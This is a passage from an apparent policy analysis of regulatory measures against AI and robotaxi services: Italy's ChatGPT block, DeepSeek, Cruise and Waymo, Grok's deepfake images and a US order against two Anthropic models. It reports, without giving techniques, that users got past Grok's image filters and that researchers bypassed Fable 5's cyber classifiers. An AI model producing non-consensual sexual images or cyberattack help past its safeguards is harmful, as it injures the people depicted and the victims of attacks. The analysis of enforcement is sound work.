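The two economists replaced this paper in 2024 with the larger study that contains the VPN figures. It covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, over four working days before the block and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and similar tasks). Users with newer accounts produced slightly more, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, or that it had distracted them.

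Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and reached a different result. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Italian users' productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block. Novices' productivity fell by about 15%, whereas the earlier study had found that beginners did better without ChatGPT. The earlier study's four days may have been too short to show how much people rely on a tool. Novices in the longer study had still not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT came back. Bonabi and colleagues take this as a sign of dependence on ChatGPT, but something other than the block could also have been holding Italian beginners back.

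Both studies cover only public projects, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also built on OpenAI's technology. Some also bypassed the block, which would make its measured effect smaller. So the best estimate for programmers is a loss of between zero and a few percent for a month. Nobody has comparable figures for students, translators or small businesses.

The benefit is even harder to weigh. No one counted the children whom the block kept away from unsuitable answers, and the privacy gains came mostly from the conditions for lifting it. The disruption was probably tolerable for a single month in 2023, because ChatGPT was new and few firms depended on it. Blocking a major chatbot today would interrupt far more work, so the Italian figures would be a poor guide to the disruption.

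### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same power eight weeks earlier against Replika, a chatbot that the American company Luka sells as a virtual friend. It used the power again in January 2025 against the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become one of the most popular apps in the world.

| | Replika | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 2 February 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 |
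| Evidence | Press reports of tests, user reviews, no age check | The Garante's own check of the service, press coverage | Privacy policy, the company's reply to questions |
| Contact before the order | None | None | Questions two days earlier |
| Cooperation | Made changes afterwards | Offered within days | Denied that EU law applied |
| Outcome | Limitation suspended on conditions in June 2023, €5 million fine in 2025 | Back after four weeks, €15 million fine annulled in 2026 | Limitation still in force in March 2026 |

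The evidence of danger was strongest for Replika. Users had complained in app store reviews about sexual content, and the app did not block users who said they were under age. The Garante also worried about emotionally fragile adults, because a virtual friend can influence them more than a search tool can. A complete suspension was easier to defend for Replika than for ChatGPT, because the danger lay in the conversations and a privacy notice would not have removed it. The Garante nevertheless let Replika return, and in 2025 it found the new age check still inadequate. It fined Luka for the original violations and opened a second investigation, into how the company trained its model. The Rome judgment would help Luka contest the fine only if Luka, too, had gained a recognised establishment in another EU country before the Garante decided.

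The Garante has also chosen milder measures for chatbots and image tools. It fined the company behind the role-play service Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The Garante (2026) says in a July 2026 document that it responded to reports of deepfakes by formally warning people who use tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make them.

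With DeepSeek, the Garante had the least evidence of actual harm but the best argument on necessity. It had asked which data the company collected, from where, and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, so ordering it to publish a notice or build a form would have been pointless.

For the same reason, the Garante could do little to enforce the limitation in China. The app had disappeared from the Italian app stores the day before the order, but a ban on processing does not by itself close a foreign website. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models. An Italian firm that runs one on its own servers sends no data to China, so the order still allows this, which makes the ban considerably less burdensome.

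The Cross-Border Data Forum says DeepSeek is effectively excluded from the Italian market. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that about a dozen European authorities are investigating the company, with no lead authority because DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU. The Garante imposed the limitation after two days of correspondence, and it still applied fourteen months later. DeepSeek could probably end it by cooperating as OpenAI did, which makes the long duration easier to justify. But the limitation is based on a refusal made in January 2025, and the Garante should check periodically whether the company still refuses.

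## Cruise robotaxis in California: a smaller fleet, then a suspension

Unlike the Garante, which blocked ChatGPT before negotiating, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) started with a milder measure against Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 the DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, had Cruise halve its fleet. Two months later, after a worse accident, it suspended the company's permits. The DMV does not have to apply the European test, but the case suits the test well because the DMV tried a restriction before a suspension.

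### From August to October 2023

On 10 August 2023 California regulators allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to run robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days about ten Cruise cars stopped in the middle of a busy street in North Beach, and another got stuck in wet concrete, according to *Cruise Agrees to Reduce Driverless Car Fleet in San Francisco After Crash*. The Motor Report's *California orders robo-taxi company to halve its fleet after multiple crashes* attributes the North Beach jam to a loss of connectivity caused by a music festival more than six kilometres away. On 17 August a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was reportedly crossing a red light with its siren on. The collision injured the car's passenger.

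The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet and Cruise agreed, according to the DMV's statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Cruise would run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the DMV had finished investigating and the company had taken "appropriate corrective actions". Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) described the request as an order.

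On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which pulling over would have made sense.

The day after the accident, Cruise showed DMV officials a video of it. According to the DMV, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had already shown the full video. Lawyers it hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case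 that it had filed a false report about the accident.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment, the stage at which the public can use the cars. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, the company had misrepresented safety information, its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk, and the danger required an immediate suspension. The suspension had no set end, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back.

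In November Cruise recalled 950 cars. Under American road safety law, a recall requires the manufacturer to remedy a safety defect, and a software update can be enough. Cruise never regained its California driverless permits. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

### Half the fleet, the same fault

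A cap on the number of cars restricts exposure. Each car keeps all its functions, but the fleet drives fewer miles. If every mile carries the same chance of a serious accident, the expected number of such accidents falls in proportion to the miles driven.

When it issued the recall, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The table uses the worse figure, one every 10 million miles, for a hypothetical fleet that drives 12 million miles a year.

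| Fleet | Miles in a year | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| Half | 6 million | 0.6 | 45% |
| One tenth | 1.2 million | 0.12 | 11% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Halving the fleet is clearly suitable, since it prevents half the expected accidents. But the fault remains in every car still on the road, and a pedestrian in front of one of them is in as much danger as before. The average time until the accident rises from ten months to twenty, which helps only if engineers find the fault in the meantime, and Cruise's engineers did not. The DMV was investigating the August incidents, but these involved a fire truck and a lost connection, and gave little indication of what the software would do with a person under the car. A fault that nobody is looking for also takes twice as long to show up in a fleet half the size.

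A cap on fleet size does even less to address failures that hit many cars at once. With half the fleet, the North Beach outage might have stopped five cars instead of ten, but five are enough to block a street.

The DMV could have chosen a condition aimed at the known problem, such as requiring a remote operator to stop the car whenever a siren was near. That would have removed most of one danger, but the cap halved all of them. A cap makes more sense when an authority has seen several unrelated failures and cannot predict the next one. This was roughly the DMV's position in August, so the cap would probably have passed the necessity step. Balancing was not a serious obstacle either, because Cruise kept half its service and had been allowed to run at all hours for only about a week, according to TTNews' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. The city had wanted a gradual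 expansion tied to safety requirements from the start, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

### How little a clean record proves

By October 2023 Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver, and none had dragged anyone before. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out what a record like this can show. Suppose that a failure has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

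e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If each mile is a trial, five million miles without a failure give an upper limit of about one failure in 1.7 million miles. Cruise's own estimate of the fault's rate was at most a sixth of that, so the record could not have ruled the fault out. A fleet has a 61% chance of covering five million miles without such an accident if one happens every 10 million miles on average, and a 95% chance if one happens every 100 million.

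Fatal accidents are rarer still. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

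An authority could also use the rule to choose a cap, since there was no particular reason to cut Cruise's fleet by half rather than by nine tenths. After n clean miles, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so another m miles should cause at most 3m/n failures on average. If the authority accepts an expected 0.1 failures, a fleet with five million clean miles may drive about 167,000 more before the next check. The invented fleet in the table would use up that allowance in five days, though the allowance grows as the fleet adds clean miles. This method is very strict because it assumes the highest failure rate consistent with the record, but a cap of one half can be generous by comparison.

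### One program in every car

The rule of three applies only to independent trials. Human drivers come fairly close to this, since one driver falling asleep at the wheel doesn't make the others more likely to. Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so a situation that makes one fail will probably make another fail too. A thousand cars driving on the same sunny afternoon therefore provide fewer than a thousand independent tests of the software.

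In the extreme case, a failure such as a network outage stops either every car or none, so a day of driving by the entire fleet counts as one trial. A year without such a failure then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/365 per day, or about one every four months, regardless of fleet size.

Updates weaken the record further, because the miles already driven were on an older version of the software. Most of the code usually stays the same, so those miles are still some evidence about the new version, but it is hard to say how much. The company updates the whole fleet at about the same time, so any mistake in the new software reaches every car by the next morning.

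Because the cars share software, a single accident is evidence about the whole fleet. Hesse's environment ministry lost the Biblis case partly because a tsunami in Japan was weak evidence about a reactor in Germany. The DMV had stronger evidence, since another Cruise car with the same software would very likely have dragged the pedestrian too. It is therefore much easier to justify stopping the whole fleet than revoking everyone's driving licence because one person drove badly.

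### Was the suspension necessary?

The suspension was suitable because it kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road, where they could have dragged another pedestrian. Its necessity is harder to establish. The DMV could have required every Cruise car to stay where it was after any impact and wait for a human. That would have protected pedestrians from this particular fault almost as well as a suspension, and cost the company far less.

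The dispute over the video weakens the case for this alternative. Such a condition works only if the company reports honestly what its cars do, and the DMV believed that Cruise had left out the worst part of an accident. KQED reported that this failure to disclose was one of the DMV's two main reasons for the suspension, along with safety. An authority that cannot trust a company's reports has little basis for saying that a milder measure would work equally well. But if the DMV had wanted to punish Cruise, a fine would have done that without taking any cars off the road.

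The urgency of the suspension is also open to question, because the DMV had the full video on 13 October and let the cars run for another eleven days. It presumably needed some of that time to study the accident. But it nearly had time to give Cruise the 10 working days that EU market surveillance law ordinarily gives a company to comment before a measure is imposed. Cruise instead had five days to challenge the suspension afterwards, according to Times of San Diego.

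The suspension is considerably easier to defend because the DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company could go on collecting data and trying out repairs. The end of the business is weaker evidence against the suspension than it seems, because Cruise itself chose to stop its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In any case, a court would judge the order by what the DMV knew in October 2023.

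### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now has a much longer record than Cruise ever had. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out at about three such crashes instead of 58. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines*, for an institute funded by insurers. They read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

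The two comparisons differ most over San Francisco. The institute found Waymo's smallest advantage there, at 35%, against 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports. Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries show its largest advantage there, at 90%. Both results could be correct, because the comparisons count different crashes and Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of town where its cars drive most.

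Waymo's total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not meet their standard. They considered only deaths, while Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and Waymo's cars have run many versions of the software over those miles. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, where Waymo's most recent trouble began.

### Off the freeways

In May 2026 several Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted its service and recalled thousands of cars in June, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight further incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing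 traffic.

From 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier restrictions and corrections had not stopped the incursions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then left the freeways in its other markets. Waymo also filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

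*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in the construction zone near San Francisco. The recall documents also record no collisions in any of the eleven incidents. From eleven incursions without a collision, we can conclude only that the chance of a collision in each is probably below about one in four. Even that limit is too low, because the three cars on 9 November apparently entered the same closure and were hardly independent trials.

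The freeway ban is easier to justify than either measure against Cruise. It fully removes a known danger, milder measures had already failed, and city trips can continue. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing with trained specialists on board also continues.

A suspension of the whole service would be much harder to defend now than in 2023. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and many of those passengers would switch to cars with human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, so human drivers might need only half a million miles to provide the trips that take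 Waymo a million, but they would still have about 1.9 injury crashes. Because a suspension could itself cause injuries, a regulator could not simply rank health above money, as the court could in *Pfizer*.

The DMV will lift the freeway ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work, which an update alone does not show. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they had driven past stopped school buses. The federal road safety agency NHTSA is now examining whether that repair worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. For freeways, the DMV should count closures, since even a million miles on open road would not test how the cars handle them. If cars with specialists on board passed 300 different closures without entering one, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 100, provided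 that Waymo did not change the relevant software during the test.

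## Grok's image editing: partial fixes, then a court ban

People used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI and X, Musk's social media platform, then introduced four sets of safeguards in January 2026. Anyone with a photo could test these safeguards in minutes, whereas California's DMV could not tell whether halving Cruise's fleet was enough until another accident happened. In March a judge in Amsterdam ruled that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked.

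### Eleven days and four fixes

Grok is available as an app, on grok.com and inside X, where people can address it publicly through the account @grok. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Many users asked it to undress people in photos that others had posted.

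The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days up to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, and that 23,338 of them appeared to show children. CCDH based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X. It classified around 65% of the sample as sexualised, a category that included people in underwear or swimwear. Only about 100 images in the sample were sexualised images that appeared to show children, so by chance alone the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate is not a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

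The companies responded in steps:

| Date in January | Fix | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children, by the companies' account | Sexualised images of women and minors, still appearing on 7 January |
| 9 | Only paying users can generate images | Anything a paying user could get past the filters |
| 14 | The @grok account stops putting real people into revealing clothes | Videos of real women stripping to bikinis, made by journalists and posted on X by 16 January |
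| 20 | Similar limits worldwide for Grok inside X and on grok.com | A video of a real man undressing, made on 9 March |

The entry for 7 January comes from Jaruszewski (2026), *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*. The journalists worked for the Guardian. The paywall was the weakest of the four fixes because it changed who could make the images but not what Grok would make. Campaigners also reported in March that a free Grok account was enough to make them.

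Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards. X announced its limits on 14 January, during these blocks, but regulators in several countries were also putting pressure on it, so it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January but left Grok running.

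### Who had to show that the safeguards worked

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February and at first got no answer. It had concluded that the regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). On 19 February it applied to the court for an urgent order through summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge gives a provisional ruling without investigating the facts in full. The court ruled on 26 March, 50 days after the letter.

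Both sides agreed that Grok must not undress real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, but they disagreed about whether it still did. On 6 March the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed such images. Three days later, after a meeting with those lawyers, Offlimits gave Grok a photo of a real man and got a video of him undressing. The companies did not dispute that Grok had never checked whether he consented.

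The Amsterdam District Court did not require Offlimits to prove how often this happened. Offlimits had to raise reasonable doubts about the safeguards, and once it had, the companies had to show that the safeguards were effective. The judge found their defence insufficient for several reasons:

- They said that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance.
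- Their January safeguards covered Grok inside X and on the website, but apparently not the app.
- They had repeated Offlimits's prompts and Grok had refused, but they reported this only for the version inside X.
- They had not tested any prompts that gave a child's age, because such tests are illegal.

The last point is hard on the companies, since the law forbade the test they needed to support their case. But a company that cannot run a test should not claim to know the result. The repeated prompts also prove little, because Offlimits had sent its examples to the companies only the day before the hearing, and a refusal after that could mean that xAI had blocked those prompts.

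Offlimits also submitted images of a fictional girl it said was about 14. The judge could not establish her age and did not decide whether the images were illegal. It was enough that users could push Grok towards the legal limit, which also left the safeguards for children in doubt.

One video was enough to refute the companies' claim that such videos were impossible. It is weak evidence of how often a safeguard fails, though, because Offlimits may have needed one attempt or a hundred. If the companies had instead said that Grok blocked 99.9% of these requests and had shown the tests behind the figure, the judge would have had to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

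This way of dividing the burden of proof also makes secrecy less useful to a company when outsiders can reproduce the system's failures. The facial recognition supplier NEC might gain from withholding evidence, but in Amsterdam a charity used a Grok account and a photo to produce enough evidence that staying silent put the company behind Grok at a disadvantage. Outsiders can reproduce failures much more easily in a public image tool than in a fraud model inside a ministry.

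xAI's last argument was that users make the images and Grok is merely their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images, whoever else may be liable for them.

### What the court banned

The judge issued separate orders against three companies:

| Company | What it may not do |
|---|---|
| xAI | Generate or distribute sexual images by partly or wholly undressing people who live in the Netherlands, without their express consent. Produce, distribute, offer, display or possess AI-generated child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
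| X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaches the bans on xAI |
| X Corp., which runs X in most of the world | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaches the first of those bans |

Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing how it has complied, and owes €100,000 for every day of non-compliance. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports a single cap of €10 million on these penalties, while PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports a cap of €10 million for each company. The judgment supports the per-company cap, so the total could reach €30 million. A company in constant breach would reach its cap after 100 days. The ban would still bind it, but Offlimits would have to go back to court for new penalties.

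The orders were enforceable immediately, so an appeal alone would not have suspended them. No appeal is publicly known.

According to Offlimits (2026), the first ban works worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. This is roughly right in practice, since to let Grok undress only people who live abroad, xAI would have to identify everyone in every photo, which would intrude on privacy more than most age checks do. But the judge did not order a worldwide stop, so if Grok undresses someone who lives in Brazil, that alone does not breach the first ban.

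The orders against the X companies are unusual because they combine a milder measure with a stricter one. Grok can stay on X as long as xAI obeys, and if xAI doesn't, X must remove it without a new decision. This saves the weeks a regulator would need to move from one measure to the next. The stricter measure is rather broad, though, since X would have to remove the whole chatbot, including the parts that only answer questions. Removing only the image functions from X would probably protect people equally well, but the X companies did not argue for that. They offered talks and said they had already explained their safeguards.

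### When a failed fix justifies a stricter measure

The judge did not apply the four-step proportionality test, because this was a civil case between a foundation and three companies. The Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), describes the penalty as "passend en geboden" (appropriate and called for) and gives little further reasoning on proportionality. If a public authority had wanted to act against Grok in January, it would have had a legitimate aim in protecting people from such images, and stopping the editing function would clearly have contributed to that aim. xAI would have contested necessity and offered a better filter instead.

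A failed fix is good evidence on necessity because it shows that a particular milder measure does not achieve the aim. The paywall's failure is almost no evidence about whether filters work, but the failure of one filter is some evidence about the next one from the same company. After the Guardian's videos of 16 January, an authority could reasonably have refused to rely on any further filter that had not been independently tested. xAI would have had to explain how the new filter was different, and the authority would not have had to show that a good filter was impossible.

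The authority should also ask what each attempt costs the people it is meant to protect. The number of images that get through is the daily rate without the fix, multiplied by the share the fix misses and by the days until something better replaces it. At CCDH's rate, Grok made about 273,000 sexualised images a day. Suppose that the paywall missed half of them during its five days as the latest fix:

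273,000 × 0.5 × 5 ≈ 680,000 images

Suppose next that the limits of 20 January missed only 1%, over the 65 days until the judgment:

273,000 × 0.01 × 65 ≈ 177,000 images

The shares are invented, because CCDH's estimate ends on 8 January. The calculation still shows that a fix can work very well and yet allow a lot of damage if nobody checks it for two months. By the same calculation, the second period would include about 1,400 images that appear to show children. Once others have copied an image, the person in it cannot get it back, so a later, stricter measure does not undo the harm done during the trial.

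Trying the milder measure first is therefore easiest to defend where a failure shows up quickly and does little lasting damage. Unlike Cruise's failures, which showed up slowly, Grok's showed up at once, but the damage lasted, so any trial should have been short. An authority could have given xAI two days to install a filter, had independent testers try to get past it, and ordered the editing function switched off if they succeeded. The testers would have needed legal permission to test the filter on images of children.

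It is doubtful whether even this trial was necessary. The obvious stricter measure was to stop Grok from editing photos of real people until the tests were done. This would have restricted only one function, which was just days old in the first week of January. Users would have lost some harmless edits and some satire for a few weeks, and could have made most of these with other software. xAI would have kept the rest of its chatbot running, whereas the Italian order led OpenAI to block all of ChatGPT. On the evidence available by about 7 January, such a restriction would very probably have passed all four steps.

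### The power the Commission did not use

The European Commission had a way to order this for Grok on X. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. While the Commission investigates a possible breach, Article 70 lets it order interim measures, meaning urgent orders on provisional findings. It has to find an infringement at first sight, and the matter must be urgent because users of the service risk serious damage. The order applies for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. If the platform disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. (A similar power under the AI Act, over general-purpose AI models, became available only in August 2026.)

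The threat of an interim measure can be enough to make a company act. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that paid users for watching videos, and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the scheme itself within that time and later made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

The European Commission moved more slowly against X. On 8 January it ordered the company to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, which preserved evidence but changed nothing for the people in the pictures. On 26 January the Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm", and that it would also examine whether X should have sent it a special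 risk report before adding Grok's functions. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that the Commission left open imposing measures if X did not change the service significantly. No interim measure over Grok's images is publicly known.

The prima facie case for an infringement was good. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Urgency was harder to show after 20 January because X could point to its new limits, which may be why the Commission held back. In March, Offlimits's video considerably weakened that argument, at least for the version of Grok used to make it.

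Article 70 has gaps of its own. It refers to damage to the "recipients of the service", meaning its users, so it doesn't clearly cover a woman without an X account whose photo someone else uploads. But many of those affected had posted their own photos on X, so the Commission could have relied on the danger to them. A DSA order against X would also have dealt mainly with Grok on the platform, and Grok's separate app and website could have continued to produce the images. The Amsterdam court avoided both problems by applying data protection law and general Dutch liability law directly to xAI.

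The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, as Vergnolle reports. That is not slow for a DSA case. On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. Meta can now inspect the file and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before making a final decision, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A procedure that takes years is reasonable for a large fine, where a mistake would be expensive and payment can be delayed. Interim measures exist because victims can't wait that long, and the Commission gave up most of their value by leaving the urgent decision to a charity and a local judge.

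### A general rule since December 2026

Court orders of this kind also depend on somebody suing. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato had to start her own case, asking the High Court in July 2026 to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). EU lawmakers instead added a general ban to the AI Act that month. It prohibits "nudification" systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December and covers video and audio as well as images. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, it also covers systems that were already on the market.

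Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new provisions. A provider breaks the rule if such images are the purpose of its system. It also breaks the rule if two things are true together:

1. The images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system is built, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that people observe or report.

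Businesses and public bodies that use a system are liable only if they use it to make such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

For an app that exists to undress people, the rule replaces case-by-case weighing. An authority doesn't have to show how many people the app has harmed or consider whether a warning would be enough, because the legislature has already decided that no benefit of the app can justify it. Grok is a general chatbot, so it would fall under the second test, which still requires a case-by-case assessment. Offlimits made its video with an ordinary request in plain language, which suggests that the outcome was foreseeable. xAI would reply that Grok refused when the company repeated the request, so the outcome was not reproducible. Both sides would argue about whether the safeguards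 were adequate, as they did in Amsterdam.

The AI Act's general rule is more lenient than the Amsterdam ban. The judge prohibited the images outright, so a single one can trigger a daily penalty for xAI, however good its filters are. Under the AI Act, a provider with reasonable and adequate safeguards does not break the law merely because one user gets past them. This standard is more proportionate for a tool with many harmless uses, but it is harder to enforce. The provisions do not specify who must prove that safeguards are inadequate, and an authority that wants to impose a fine normally has to prove the breach. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines would be most useful if they specified how many attacks a filter must withstand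 and who should carry out those attacks.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Amsterdam judgment supports her doubt, since existing law was enough to ban the images. But the new rule fills a gap, because the Commission's powers under the DSA don't cover apps unconnected to a large platform. It does not make anyone act faster, though. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect. For Grok, which runs on xAI's own model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcing the ban, and the Commission has yet to finish its investigation of X.

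## The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The European Commission left Grok running while it investigated, but in June 2026 the American government forced two models from the AI company Anthropic offline about a day after hearing of a weakness. Nobody had reported any harm, and the government worked out the details afterwards.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version. Classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) stopped it from answering anything that looked useful for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted members of the Project Glasswing programme could use it, for defensive work such as finding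 and repairing flaws in their own software.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to bypass part of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary about it on 11 June.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national other than a permanent resident, including its own foreign staff. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had withdrawn both models from everyone, including Americans. Its other models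 stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional safeguard.

### Reasons on the record and reasons in the press

These dates and terms are well documented. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and Anthropic has confirmed Amazon's finding that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's reasons are much less certain. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the danger. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by countries such as Russia and China, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did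 not explain which of these uses the models made possible.

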